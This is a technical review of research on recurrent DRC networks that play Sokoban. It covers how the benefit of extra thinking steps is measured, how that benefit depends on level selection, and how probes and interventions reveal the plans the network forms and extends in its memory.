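# How the benefit of extra thinking steps changes during training in recurrent Sokoban agents

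## Sokoban, the recurrent network and the thinking-step test

A recurrent neural network trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban solves more puzzles when experimenters make it wait a few steps before its first move. The size of this benefit changes during training.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind described the benefit of extra thinking steps in fully trained networks. They asked whether a general-purpose network could learn to plan without a built-in planning procedure. They judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from little data, and do better with more time to compute. Making the network wait before it acts tests the last of these.

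Two later studies tracked the benefit during training. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained networks of the same design and tested checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. (Other papers cite this work as Taufeeque et al., after the first author of its revised version.) Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested checkpoints from the early part of training and also decoded the network's planned moves from its memory. The three studies use the same game, the same family of networks and nearly the same test, but they do not all measure the benefit in the same way.

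### The game

Sokoban is played on a grid of walls, floor squares, boxes and targets. The player moves one square up, down, left or right. Moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box blocks the box, neither it nor the player moves. The version in these studies has four boxes and four targets, and the player solves a level by getting a box onto every target. The player always sees the whole board, and moves are deterministic.

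Sokoban is hard because the player can push boxes but never pull them, so some mistakes are permanent. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, give the simplest case, a box in a corner that has no target. Suppose a box stands against the top wall, one square to the left of the top right corner. Its target lies further left along the same wall, and the player stands immediately to the left of the box. If the player first moves right, the box slides into the corner. To get it out, the player would have to stand above it or to its right, and both places are wall. The level has four boxes for four targets, so it is lost after one move. The player should instead walk four squares, down and around the box into the corner, and push left from there.

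Fatal pushes can also look sensible, as when a box pushed onto a target blocks the only way to another box. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, note that Sokoban in general is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the puzzle. Even on these small boards, computation done before the first push can prevent errors that no later computation can repair.

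### The network

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced. Its memory is laid out like the board, with a column of numbers for each square, and the network updates this memory one or more times before each move. In DRC(D,N), D is the number of memory layers and N is the number of times the network runs through all of them per move. Most of the evidence on thinking steps comes from DRC(3,3).

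A move begins with an encoder, which turns the image of the board at step t into a grid of features, iₜ. The encoder is convolutional: it slides the same small filters over the whole grid and so treats every square alike. The features then go to a stack of D ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM is a network unit with a lasting memory, the cell state, and with gates that control what enters and leaves it. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory is a grid. At each update a layer computes

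new cell state = forget gate × old cell state + input gate × candidate values

output = output gate × tanh(new cell state)

where the multiplication goes number by number and tanh squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1. The gates and the candidate values come from 3×3 convolutions over the encoded board, the layer's own previous output, and the output of the layer below. The bottom layer has nothing below it and takes the top layer's output from the previous pass instead.

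One pass through all D layers is a tick. Write f for the computation in one tick, and s for the cell states and outputs of all the layers together. The network makes N ticks on the same encoded board:

sₜ = f(f(… f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ) …, iₜ), iₜ), with f applied N times.

Each layer has its own weights and reuses them at every tick. By Taufeeque and colleagues' count, a DRC(3,3) therefore runs through nine layers in sequence to choose one action, although it has weights for only three.

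Repetition matters partly because a 3×3 filter carries information only one square at a time, so relating a box on one side of the board to a target on the other takes many layer applications. Guez and colleagues added a shortcut that pools each layer's output over the entire board and feeds the summary back in at the next tick, but the summary does not preserve where things are on the board.

After the last tick, a small fully connected network takes the top layer's output and the encoded board and produces a probability for each possible action (the policy) and an estimate of the reward still to come (the value). The agent then acts, and the memory sₜ carries over unchanged to the next step. Anokhin and colleagues call this carrying of memory between steps temporal recurrence, and distinguish it from repeated passes over a single observation. A DRC(3,3) has both, while a DRC(1,1) makes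 a single pass through a single layer per step and so can build on earlier computation only through carried memory.

### Training and rewards

Training is model-free. Nobody gives the network a simulator of the game or a search procedure, and no part of it has the explicit job of predicting the next board. It plays levels, collects rewards, and adjusts its weights. The method in all three studies is actor-critic learning, in which the policy is the actor and the value estimate is the critic. Suppose the network takes action a, the reward that follows adds up to g, and the critic had predicted v. The policy's weights then move in the direction

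(g − v) × ∇ log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability that the policy gave to a. Actions that turn out better than predicted become more likely, and actions that turn out worse become less likely.

The network receives a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, and it loses 1 for pushing a box off a target. It also loses a small amount on every step, 0.01 in the set-ups of Guez and colleagues and of Bush and colleagues, and 0.1 in that of Garriga-Alonso and colleagues. All three set-ups discount future reward by a factor of 0.97 per step. At thirty steps, the median solution length that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues report for their training levels, a reward counts for about 40% of its undiscounted value.

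Delay therefore reduces the agent's return through both the step penalty and the discount. The agent receives no reward for computation itself, so extra computation steps are worth taking during training only if they lead to more solved levels or shorter solutions.

### The levels and how they were filtered

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018), in *boxoban levels*, published the puzzles on which all three studies rely. Each Boxoban level is a 10×10 grid, and because the outer ring is always wall, play takes place on 8×8 squares. There are three difficulty sets. The unfiltered set has 900,000 training levels, 100,000 validation levels and 1,000 test levels. The medium set has 450,000 training levels and 50,000 validation levels, and the hard set has 3,332 levels in all. (The 2019 paper calls the 50,000 held-out medium levels a test set; the repository and later papers call them validation levels.)

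Unfiltered levels come straight from a random generator. To make the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1) with its memory wiped at every step. This network solved around 95% of the unfiltered levels. They then generated more levels and kept those that it failed to solve in ten attempts. For the hard set, they trained a stronger network, a DRC(3,3) with its memory intact, on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85%. They then tested it on a separate batch of medium levels and kept the first 3,332 that it failed to solve in ten attempts.

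"Medium" and "hard" are thus defined by which levels two particular networks failed to solve, not by solution length or difficulty for people. The medium filter selected levels that a network without carried memory fails to solve, and some of these presumably require computation to build up over several steps. Extra thinking steps should therefore help more on medium levels than on a random sample. The unfiltered set still contains some difficult levels, since nobody removed them.

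The networks in the training studies learned from unfiltered levels, while the thinking-step tests mostly use medium and hard ones. A solve rate on medium levels therefore measures performance on puzzles that are harder than the usual training puzzle but have the same size and rules.

### Thinking steps

A thinking step is a step before the first move in which the network updates its memory without affecting the game, so the board stays the same. The papers call this extra computation "thinking", but the test does not show what the computation consists of.

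Experimenters impose thinking steps in two ways. Guez and colleagues override the policy at the start of the episode with up to ten "no-op" actions, which leave the game unchanged. Bush and colleagues also hold the agent still, usually for five steps. The main network of Garriga-Alonso and colleagues has only the four movement actions, so it cannot stand still. Instead, they feed it the first observation for up to sixteen steps, updating its memory each time, before letting it play.

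Forcing the agent to stay still and repeating an observation should have the same effect on the network, because the board is its only input and does not change in either case. The two procedures could differ in how steps are counted. Episodes end after roughly 120 steps, and a forced stationary step may count toward that limit, whereas a repeated observation need not. This would affect only levels that the network solves close to the limit.

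According to the recurrence formula, if the encoded board stays at i₁ for n thinking steps, the network applies f to the initial memory N × (n + 1) times, always with the same i₁, before choosing its first real move. The only thing that separates one thinking step from the next is the action the network produces at the end of each, which the experimenter ignores. Six thinking steps give a DRC(3,3) 6 × 3 = 18 more ticks, or 18 × 3 = 54 more layer applications. It therefore makes its first move after 63 layer applications instead of nine, using the same weights and the same information about the level.

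The amount of computation in a thinking step varies between network designs. Over five steps, a DRC(3,3) runs for 15 ticks. Bush and colleagues also tested a DRC(1,9), which runs for 45 ticks, and a DRC(9,1), which runs for five. All three perform 45 layer applications over those steps, while a DRC(1,1) performs only five. Comparing two checkpoints of one network after the same number of steps avoids this problem.

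### Two ways of counting the benefit

The baseline solve rate is the share of levels that a network solves with no thinking steps, and this report uses it as the measure of skill. The thinking-step gain is the solve rate with thinking steps minus the baseline solve rate, in percentage points. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this difference the "planning effect", which implies that the gain comes from planning.

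The newly solved share is the share of levels that the network fails without thinking steps but solves with them. It does not subtract levels that the network solves without thinking steps but fails with them. Such levels exist because extra thinking steps can also lead the network to replace a good opening with a bad one.

Take ten levels, numbered 1 to 10. Without thinking steps a network solves levels 1 to 6, so its baseline solve rate is 60%. With thinking steps it solves levels 1 to 5 and also levels 7 and 8, but it now fails level 6. Its solve rate is 70% and the gain is 10 points. The newly solved share is 20%, since levels 7 and 8 are both new. In general,

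thinking-step gain = newly solved share − newly lost share.

When Garriga-Alonso and colleagues gave their fully trained DRC(3,3) six thinking steps, it newly solved 6.87% of the medium validation levels and newly failed 2.23%, a net gain of 4.64 points. Counting only the newly solved levels makes the benefit look about one and a half times as large.

The two counts also behave differently when extra steps do no good. If waiting changed which levels a network solves but not how many, the gain would be about zero, while the newly solved share would still be positive because it does not subtract the levels lost. Guez and colleagues and Garriga-Alonso and colleagues report solve rates at different numbers of thinking steps, from which the gain follows by subtraction. Bush and colleagues instead plot the newly solved share for their checkpoints. They call it the percentage of "extra" levels solved,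 and explain in their appendix that it counts levels the agent cannot solve by default but can solve after five thinking steps. Their curve therefore does not continue a curve of the gain, even where the level set is the same.

### Reading plans out of the memory

Solve rates show that waiting helps, but not what changes inside the network. To study those changes, researchers use probes, which are simple linear classifiers trained to read a specific piece of information from a network's activations.

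For every square of the board, Bush and colleagues train probes to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each answer is up, down, left, right, or never again in this episode. They get the correct answers by letting the agent play the episode to its end and recording what it did. The smallest probe takes as input only the 32 numbers that one layer's cell state holds for the square in question. It computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. It has 5 × 32 = 160 weights, too few to work out a Sokoban solution by itself. The same kind of probe does far worse when trained on the raw board, so the network must have computed and stored the information about future moves. Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of what the agent is about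 to do.

Plain accuracy would be a poor score for such a probe, because on most squares the right answer is "never". Suppose that is so for 58 of 64 squares. A classifier that always answers "never" is right 91% of the time and has found out nothing about the plan. Macro F1 corrects for this. For each answer, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that answer that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the probe finds. The F1 score combines them:

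F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five answers, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. A perfect probe scores 1. The classifier that always predicts "never" scores 0.95 on that answer and zero on the four directions, so its macro F1 is 0.19.

The labels record what the agent goes on to do, so a high macro F1 means that the agent's memory already contains its upcoming moves. An agent that stored and followed a plan that fails to solve the level would also score well.

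## Solve-rate tests on finished networks

### How large the gain is

Researchers first measured the benefit of waiting in networks that had finished training. Guez and colleagues took DRC networks trained on unfiltered levels and made them wait for up to ten steps at the start of each episode. Five networks played the same 5,000 medium levels, and their solve rates rose by about 5 percentage points.

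A plain LSTM, whose memory is a single list of numbers with no grid layout, did not improve when it waited. Every recurrent network starts an episode with a blank memory, so if waiting helped only by giving that memory time to fill, the plain LSTM should have improved too. The comparison is limited, though, because plain LSTMs play Sokoban much worse than DRCs and may fail medium levels for reasons that waiting would not fix. Even a larger LSTM than the one Guez and colleagues used in the waiting test solved only 74% of unfiltered test levels after a billion training steps, against 99% for a DRC(3,3).

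The most precise measurement comes from Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the revised version of the study by Garriga-Alonso and colleagues. They trained a DRC(3,3) for two billion steps and tested it on all 50,000 medium validation levels. It solved 76.6% of them with no thinking steps and 81.3% with six. The 95% confidence interval for the gain, calculated from the numbers of levels gained and lost, is about plus or minus 0.3 points. This interval covers chance in the choice of levels but not differences between training runs. They trained five networks of this design and picked one for their detailed tests.

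Bush and colleagues trained their DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, about an eighth as long, after which it solved 97.3% of unfiltered test levels. They gave it between zero and five thinking steps on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels, and it solved more levels in both sets when it waited. Their finished agent always takes the action it rates most probable, so random action sampling cannot explain the difference. However, with only 1,000 levels per set, the 95% interval would extend nearly 2 points to either side if waiting made the agent solve some levels and fail others at the rates Taufeeque and colleagues found. The test could then confirm a gain of 5 points but not distinguish it from a gain of 4.

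Other DRC designs benefit to different degrees. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(9,1) and a DRC(1,9) for 100 million steps each. With five thinking steps, the DRC(9,1) solved an additional 5.3% of medium levels and the DRC(1,9) an additional 0.8%. The smaller gain is eight levels in a thousand and could easily be chance. Since the DRC(1,9) makes nine times as many ticks during the thinking steps, the number of repetitions alone does not determine the benefit. But the DRC(1,9) has the weights of only one layer, and it is also the weaker player, solving 84.9% of unseen unfiltered levels while the DRC(9,1) solves 94.2%.

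### Waits longer than six steps

In the first version of their paper, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues reported that the solve rate improves only up to six thinking steps. In the revision, Taufeeque and colleagues added that it falls slightly between six and 16 steps. They also wrote in an appendix caption that more thinking steps improve performance, which is true only up to six steps.

Guez and colleagues took their result as a sign that the networks had learned a "scalable strategy", which they compute and refine through a series of identical steps. On 10×10 levels, however, further refinement stops helping after about 18 extra ticks. A conventional search program that kept its best solution so far would not get worse with more time. The network may do worse with more time because it rarely sees a long run of identical boards in training, so a long wait could push its memory into states it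 never learned to use.

Very long waits occasionally help on other puzzles. The part of the network that chooses actions accepts only 10×10 boards, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a simple readout from the last memory layer and ran the modified network on a public collection of Sokoban levels, many of them larger. They tried seven waits, doubling from 2 to 128 steps. For most sets in the collection, two to four steps gave some benefit and longer waits gave no more. One large level needed 128 steps. The network solved another with waits of up to 16 steps but failed with 32 or more. These are single levels from sets of 10 to 155 puzzles, and picking the best of seven waits after the fact will produce some successes by luck.

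### Levels gained, lost and solved faster

A net gain of under 5 points conceals a larger amount of change. Taufeeque and colleagues compared the network's results on each medium level with six thinking steps and with none:

| Result with six thinking steps | Share of levels |
|---|---:|
| Solved, previously unsolved | 6.87% |
| Unsolved, previously solved | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with a better return | 18.98% |
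| Solved both times, with the same return | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, with a worse return | 5.26% |
| Unsolved both times, with the same or a better return | 15.14% |
| Unsolved both times, with a worse return | 1.36% |

Adding up the rows reproduces the two solve rates:

without thinking steps: 2.23 + 18.98 + 50.16 + 5.26 = 76.63%

with six thinking steps: 6.87 + 18.98 + 50.16 + 5.26 = 81.27%

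The exact gain is 4.64 points. Subtracting the rounded solve rates gives the figure of 4.7 that appears in the paper.

Of 50,000 levels, the network solved about 3,435 only with thinking steps and about 1,115 only without them. Without thinking steps, it failed 23.37% of the levels, and adding the steps let it solve 29% of those. The steps made it fail only 3% of the levels it otherwise solved, so their effect looks less haphazard in percentages than in raw counts. The losses still equal about a third of the gains because, without thinking steps, the network solved more than three times as many levels as it failed.

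Waiting also changes how many moves the network takes on levels it can solve with or without the wait. On a solved level, the box rewards and the finishing reward add up to the same total whatever the route. Only the penalty of 0.1 per step changes the return, so a higher return means a shorter solution. About a quarter of the levels solved both times took fewer moves after the wait, and 7% took more.

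Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level of each kind. In one, the network walks back and forth several times before pushing a box if it has no thinking steps, but goes straight to the right box if it has them. In the other, the thinking steps lead the network to start with a different box, and it then has to backtrack to reach the remaining three.

This comparison does not penalize thinking steps, since half the levels could hardly have had identical returns if it did. Under the rewards used in training, six stationary steps would reduce the return by 0.6, so waiting six steps and then finding a solution four moves shorter would still give a lower return.

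Even with the wait, the network fails almost 19% of medium levels. Guez and colleagues trained another DRC(3,3) network directly on medium levels, and it solved 91.5% of them without waiting after a billion training steps. Training on medium levels therefore helps more than giving extra thinking steps to a network trained only on easier ones.

### Which levels benefit

Extra thinking steps help more on levels with long solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues computed the optimal (shortest) solution to each level with A*, a standard search algorithm, and grouped the levels by the number of thinking steps at which the network first solved them. Levels that took more thinking steps had longer optimal solutions on average.

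Sorting by difficulty could also explain why levels solved after longer waits have longer solutions. Each length of wait gives the network another attempt at the levels it has failed so far, and levels still unsolved after several attempts will tend to be difficult, even if long waits do not specifically help with long solutions. A DRC(1,1) that Taufeeque and colleagues tested in the same way provides some evidence against this explanation. It also benefits from waiting, but the levels it solves after longer waits do not have longer solutions. Sorting by difficulty should have produced the same trend in both networks. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the smaller network has a limited capacity to plan, so extra steps do not help it plan further ahead. However, their DRC(1,1) also trained less stably than the original, so this contrast is only moderate evidence.

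Difficulty for A* turns out to be a poor guide to which levels benefit. A* repeatedly examines the most promising position it has reached, which is the one with the lowest value of

f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps taken so far and h is an estimate of the number still needed. Here h is the sum, over the four boxes, of the distance from each box to its nearest target, counted in horizontal and vertical squares. This estimate ignores walls, the walking that the player must do between pushes, and the fact that two boxes cannot share a target. When those things matter a great deal, A* examines many positions before it finds the solution.

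The number of positions that A* examines (or "expands") is therefore a second measure of difficulty, and it can differ widely from solution length. A* may expand few positions when a long solution runs through corridors that leave little choice, and many when a short solution has many plausible alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues compared this number with the thinking steps that the network needed, and reported no correlation in one version of the paper and a weak one in a later version. If the network searched like A*, levels with many expanded positions should have needed clearly more thinking steps. The result is evidence against that kind of search, but the network may still plan in other ways, including by searching with a better estimate of the distance to a solution.

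### Later first boxes on rescued levels

On levels that the network fails without thinking steps but solves with six, the thinking steps change the order and timing of its pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded when each box reached a target. With thinking steps, the network placed its first box about four steps later on average. It also placed the second and third boxes later, but the fourth slightly sooner. Across all levels, thinking steps barely changed the times of the first three boxes, so the delay is specific to the levels that the network solves only with thinking steps.

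By definition, the network without thinking steps never got all four boxes onto targets on these levels, so its time for the fourth box cannot be a finishing time. The delay of the first three boxes is therefore a more reliable result than the fourth-box figure.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is greedy by default and takes the reward for an easy box even when it should push another box first. In one of their case studies, three of the boxes, A, B and C, have targets a, b and c. Without thinking steps, the network starts by pushing C one square to the right. When it then tries to push A to a, it blocks B's way to b and loses the level. After six thinking steps, it pushes A to a first, which leaves room to push B to b and then C to c.

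The training rewards encourage some of this haste, since discounting makes a reward that comes four steps later worth about 0.89 as much. On easy levels, placing the nearest box immediately is usually right.

Waiting might help the network solve a level by preventing it from acting before it has a usable plan, or by letting it find a solution it would not have found while moving. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that both happen. They point out that even without thinking steps, the first box takes more than six steps on average to reach its target, so in many cases the network would already have had six steps of computation before it placed a box. But a push can make the level unsolvable well before any box reaches a target, for example by moving a box into a corner, and this weakens their argument. Separating the two explanations requires evidence about what the network computes during the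 wait, not just solve rates.

### The effect of choosing medium levels

Nearly all of these measurements use medium levels, which Guez and colleagues selected in a way that may increase the gain. They kept levels that a network without carried memory had failed to solve, and some of these may mainly require the kind of accumulated computation that waiting provides.

Anokhin and colleagues provide evidence that carried memory makes a large difference in Sokoban. They trained agents with and without it, gave both kinds about the same computation per step, and varied how they divided it among layers. At the smallest computation budget, the best agent with carried memory had four layers. The best agent without it had eight and still earned a much lower return. Agents with carried memory also did better at the two larger budgets. Additional layers within a step therefore did not make up for the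 loss of earlier computation, and a network that starts afresh at every move should fail some levels for that reason alone. These experiments compared average returns, not results on individual levels, so they support the argument but do not measure how many medium levels such a network fails for this reason.

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a deep network with no memory between steps, which allows a rough check. If the medium set favours networks that carry memory between steps, the ResNet should do worse on it than a DRC(3,3) that is equally good on unfiltered levels. When each network had reached 97.9% on unfiltered test levels during training, the DRC(3,3) solved 66.6% of medium levels and the ResNet 59.4%. But when each had reached 95.4%, the ResNet was slightly ahead on medium levels, with 50.0% against 47.9%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network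 perform similarly on harder sets when they perform similarly on easier ones. It is therefore plausible that levels that reward waiting are more common in the medium set, but the evidence is mixed, and how much more common they are is unknown. A better test would compare the gain from extra thinking steps on medium levels with the gain on unfiltered levels of the same solution length.

The hard set has a related problem, because it consists of levels that one DRC(3,3) failed ten times. Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC(3,3) solves 42.8% of these levels with no thinking steps, so their difficulty partly reflects the weaknesses of one training run. The network used to filter the levels also acted without any forced wait, so the set may contain unusually many levels where this kind of network makes an early mistake that waiting would prevent.

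Unfiltered levels avoid the selection but leave almost no room for improvement. Taufeeque and colleagues report a baseline solve rate of 99.3% on the 1,000 unfiltered test levels, so the network fails seven. Even if waiting let it solve all seven, the solve rate would rise by only 0.7 percentage points.

The likely gain is smaller still. The network that Guez and colleagues used as a filter solved around 95% of unfiltered levels, so levels that would pass the medium filter make up at most about 5% of what the generator produces. Suppose that waiting raises the solve rate by 4.64 points on those levels and has no effect on the rest. The gain on unfiltered levels would then be at most

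0.05 × 4.64 ≈ 0.23 points,

or about two levels in a thousand. A test on 1,000 levels could not reliably detect this. Finding no gain on unfiltered levels would therefore not show that a network had lost the ability to use extra time. Equally, the gain of nearly 5 points on medium levels describes what waiting does on a small and difficult fraction of the kind of puzzle on which the network trained.

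### One measurement per training run

A solve-rate test at the end of training measures the gain from extra thinking steps at that point but doesn't show how the gain changed during training. The 4.64-point gain that Taufeeque and colleagues measured after two billion steps of training could have been rising slowly the whole time. It could also have reached that size early and stayed there, or have been larger at some point and shrunk as the network learned to solve more levels without extra thinking steps.

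Comparing finished networks from different studies does not help show which of these histories is right. With extra thinking steps, Bush and colleagues' DRC(9,1) solved an additional 5.3% of medium levels after 100 million training steps, close to the gain of the DRC(3,3), which trained twenty times as long. But the two networks also differ in their layers, training set-up and number of thinking steps, and any of these differences could hide an effect of longer training. To find out when the benefit appears and whether it is still growing, researchers have to repeat the test on checkpoints from a single run.

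## Studies of what the network computes during the extra steps

Extra thinking steps can help only once the network has learned to store information about future moves in its memory and carry it from one step to the next. Another pass through the layers must also tend to improve that information, and the network must use it to choose its move.

A network can form a plan without being able to improve it over extra steps. Taufeeque and colleagues could predict future pushes from the activations of their memoryless ResNet almost as well as from those of their DRC(3,3). The ResNet plays Sokoban reasonably well, but it builds its plan from scratch in its early and middle layers at every step, so waiting does not improve the plan.

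### A plan that guides the moves

Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 episodes of unfiltered levels and tested them on 1,000 others. Probes using the final layer of the DRC(3,3)'s memory predicted the agent's steps with a macro F1 of 0.85 and the box pushes with 0.87 (averages of the scores listed for the five possible answers). Probes given only the raw board scored 0.23 and 0.25, barely better than always answering "never".

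The decoded maps usually show connected routes from boxes to targets. They contain mistakes, mostly in how the agent walks between pushes, and later steps nearly always correct them. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network plans the pushes first and then the walking between them.

To test whether the network uses these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one and edited the memory while the agent played:

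new memory at a square = old memory at that square + w,

where w is the list of 32 weights that a probe had learned for a particular answer. They wrote "never" along the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one. Where the choice concerned the agent's own path, it took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer they edited. Where it concerned a box's path, the figure was 56% to 81%. Random vectors of similar size had the same effect about 30% of the time for the agent's path and 4% to 32% for the box's, with large differences between one random vector and another.

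Changing a plan is easy on these levels because either route solves them. On ordinary hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues got the push direction they wanted about half the time. In 82.5% of a smaller sample, they could switch the push to at least one of the other three directions without causing an obvious deadlock.

### How the plan grows during a wait

Bush and colleagues then held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes and applied the probes after each of the 15 ticks. The probes' macro F1 rose over the ticks in all three layers, for both the agent's movements and box pushes.

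Some rise is inevitable, because the memory starts out blank. The probes may also misread the ticks in the middle of a step, since Bush and colleagues trained them only on the memory as it stands after the third tick. But neither point explains why the plan should keep improving from one whole step to the next, as it does in the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained. They measured the length of the plan by starting at each box, following the chain of predicted pushes from square to square, and adding up the chains. The plans grew longer over the thinking steps, and their accuracy started low and rose quickly. Plans in the DRC(1,1) improved too but stayed less accurate, with an F1 score of about 60% against 84% for the DRC(3,3). (These scores pool all the answers, so they are not comparable with macro F1.)

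Bush and colleagues treat macro F1 as a measure of how good the plan is, but the score would also rise if the network settled on a bad opening during the extra steps and then followed it. To show that the plan also gets better at solving the level, researchers would need a test in which the right opening is known in advance.

### Corridors that the first push can block

Bush and colleagues built such a test by hand. Each level has a corridor with a single entrance, and a box and a target at its far end. The entrance square is also a target, with another box next to it. The agent starts beside this nearer box, so a single push earns the reward for putting a box on a target. But that push blocks the corridor, so the agent can never reach the box at the far end. To solve the level, the agent must first push the nearer box out of the way and enter the corridor.

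There were eight designs, each with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, which Bush and colleagues also rotated and reflected. (They count 80 levels for each length, although eight designs in eight orientations make only 64.) They then found how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half the levels:

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed | Layer applications before the first move |
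|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 | 18 |
| 10 | 2 | 27 |
| 14 | 3 | 36 |

The text of the paper gives the second length as 4, apparently a misprint, since no corridor in the set has that length.

Each extra thinking step thus lets the agent handle a corridor about four squares longer. If waiting only let the memory settle, or made the agent less hasty in general, the same wait should have been enough for every length. Long winding corridors could also take the network longer because they are probably rarer in the training levels. The decoded plans favour the simpler explanation that longer paths take more steps to plan. In five levels with 14-square corridors, the plan at the third tick, when the agent would normally act, is to step straight into the nearer box. Over the following ticks, a path grows backward from the far end of the corridor. When the path reaches the entrance, the planned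 direction for the nearer box changes, and the agent goes on to solve the level.

Waiting could help by preventing premature moves or by letting the network find solutions it would otherwise miss. In the corridor levels, the network can find the solution within a few steps, but without the wait, its first move has already made the level unsolvable. The relative importance of the two effects may differ on the medium levels, where the first push usually comes later.

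### Writing the missing part of the plan into memory

If the agent solves these levels because the path grows during the thinking steps, then supplying the end of that path directly should let it solve them without those steps. Bush and colleagues tried this on 200 similar levels, called "Cutoff" levels, which they made from 25 designs in eight orientations. The agent starts one square away from the nearer box. The fully trained agent solved none of the 200 without thinking steps and the vast majority with them.

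They then let the agent play without waiting and edited its memory at every tick until the agent moved the nearer box. In one version, they wrote to memory only that the agent would step onto the entrance square in the direction that leads into the corridor. In another, they wrote only that the nearer box would go sideways, and in a third, they wrote both. All three versions led the agent to solve levels it otherwise fails, at rates that depended on the layer and the strength of the edit.

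The edit about the agent's path is the most informative because it contains nothing about the nearer box, so the network still had to derive that a box must not go where the agent will walk. This edit worked very well in the second layer, where the edit about the box did no better than random vectors. In the third layer, the edit about the box was more successful than the edit about the path. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between planned moves either in the second layer or between the second and third layers. This inference is a guess based on the pattern of success rates, but the main result, that one correct entry in the memory can replace several steps of waiting, does not depend on it.

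### How repeated passes lengthen a plan

Probes show that a path grows but not what makes it grow. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the weights of the DRC(3,3) from the 2024 study, in *Interpreting learned search*, another version of their paper on path channels. Each of the network's three layers outputs 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers laid out like the board. They labelled 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. A typical path channel represents one direction, and a high value at a square means that a box (or the agent) will leave that square in that direction.

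They traced how a route for a box takes shape:

1. The filters that process the image write the first pieces of a route. They mark a few squares ahead of each box and a few squares leading up to each target.
2. Filters that they call plan extension kernels copy a high value from one square to the next. Some extend a route forward from a box and others extend it backward from a target. Separate kernels make turns by passing the value to the channel for another direction. The kernels for straight lines have larger weights, so a route tends to turn only when it can no longer go straight.
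3. Walls, boxes and targets contribute negative values, which stop the route from running into them or past them.
4. If a route reaches a dead end, the negative values there spread back along it through the same kernels. The route weakens, and another branch can take over.
5. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the one with the higher value survives.

The effect of repetition is easiest to see in a straight corridor. Let a(x) be the value at square x in the channel for pushes to the right. Leaving out the gates and the other channels, one layer application does roughly this:

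new a(x) = squash[a(x) + w × a(x − 1) + w′ × a(x + 1) − stop(x)],

where w extends a route forward, w′ extends it backward, and stop(x) is large at obstacles. Suppose a box stands on square 1 and its target is square 8, so the plan needs a push to the right from each of squares 1 to 7. At first only squares 1 and 7 have high values. One application adds squares 2 and 6, the next adds 3 and 5, and the third fills in square 4. The plan gets longer only because the network repeats the same operation.

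One square per layer application is an upper limit, because the filters are only three squares wide. It would allow nine squares per step, and the corridor test suggests about four. Turns take longer because of their smaller weights, and a false start costs the time needed to undo it. (Nobody has looked for these kernels in Bush and colleagues' network. Taufeeque and colleagues did find them in four more networks that they trained from different random starts.)

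Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the network dropped a blocked route on a 20×20 level. The route, growing backward from the target, went straight at a fork, turned at a wall and then ran into another wall. Negative values spread back from there until the side branch at the fork became stronger and joined the route coming from the box. When they forced the values at the last wall to be positive, the original route stayed and the plan led through the wall. They made similar edits at moments from 512 levels when part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value. Removing the negative value preserved the plan in 85% of cases for channels that hold moves more than about ten steps away, and in 49% for channels that hold nearer moves.

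Another of their experiments shows how much the network relies on plans built up over several steps. On medium levels, they replaced the contents of the path channels with what the network would compute from the previous board alone, starting from a blank memory. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels. The larger number of path channels is therefore not the main reason for the difference.

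The same mechanism limits how much extra thinking steps can help. On boards much larger than those used in training, the values fade as a route gets longer, and a plan disappears after 10 to 15 squares. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network fails zig-zag levels larger than 15×15 however many thinking steps it gets. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 let it solve zig-zag levels up to 25×25. Fading probably matters less on ordinary 10×10 levels, where the playing area is eight squares wide. But six thinking steps already add 54 layer applications, so most routes that can connect should have connected by then. This may be why more steps bring no further gain.

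### Whether to call it search

Bush and colleagues describe what happens during the extra steps as a "search-based planning procedure". They define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and using them to guide actions. Their evidence that the agent evaluates plans comes from decoded plans on hand-made levels. In one level, the plan first sends a box down a short corridor, where the box would cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the plan sends the box by a longer route. In other levels, the plan first sends two boxes to the same target, then switches one of them to a different target. These examples show that the network revises its plans, but Bush and colleagues chose them as illustrations and do not say how often revisions occur or how often they improve the plan.

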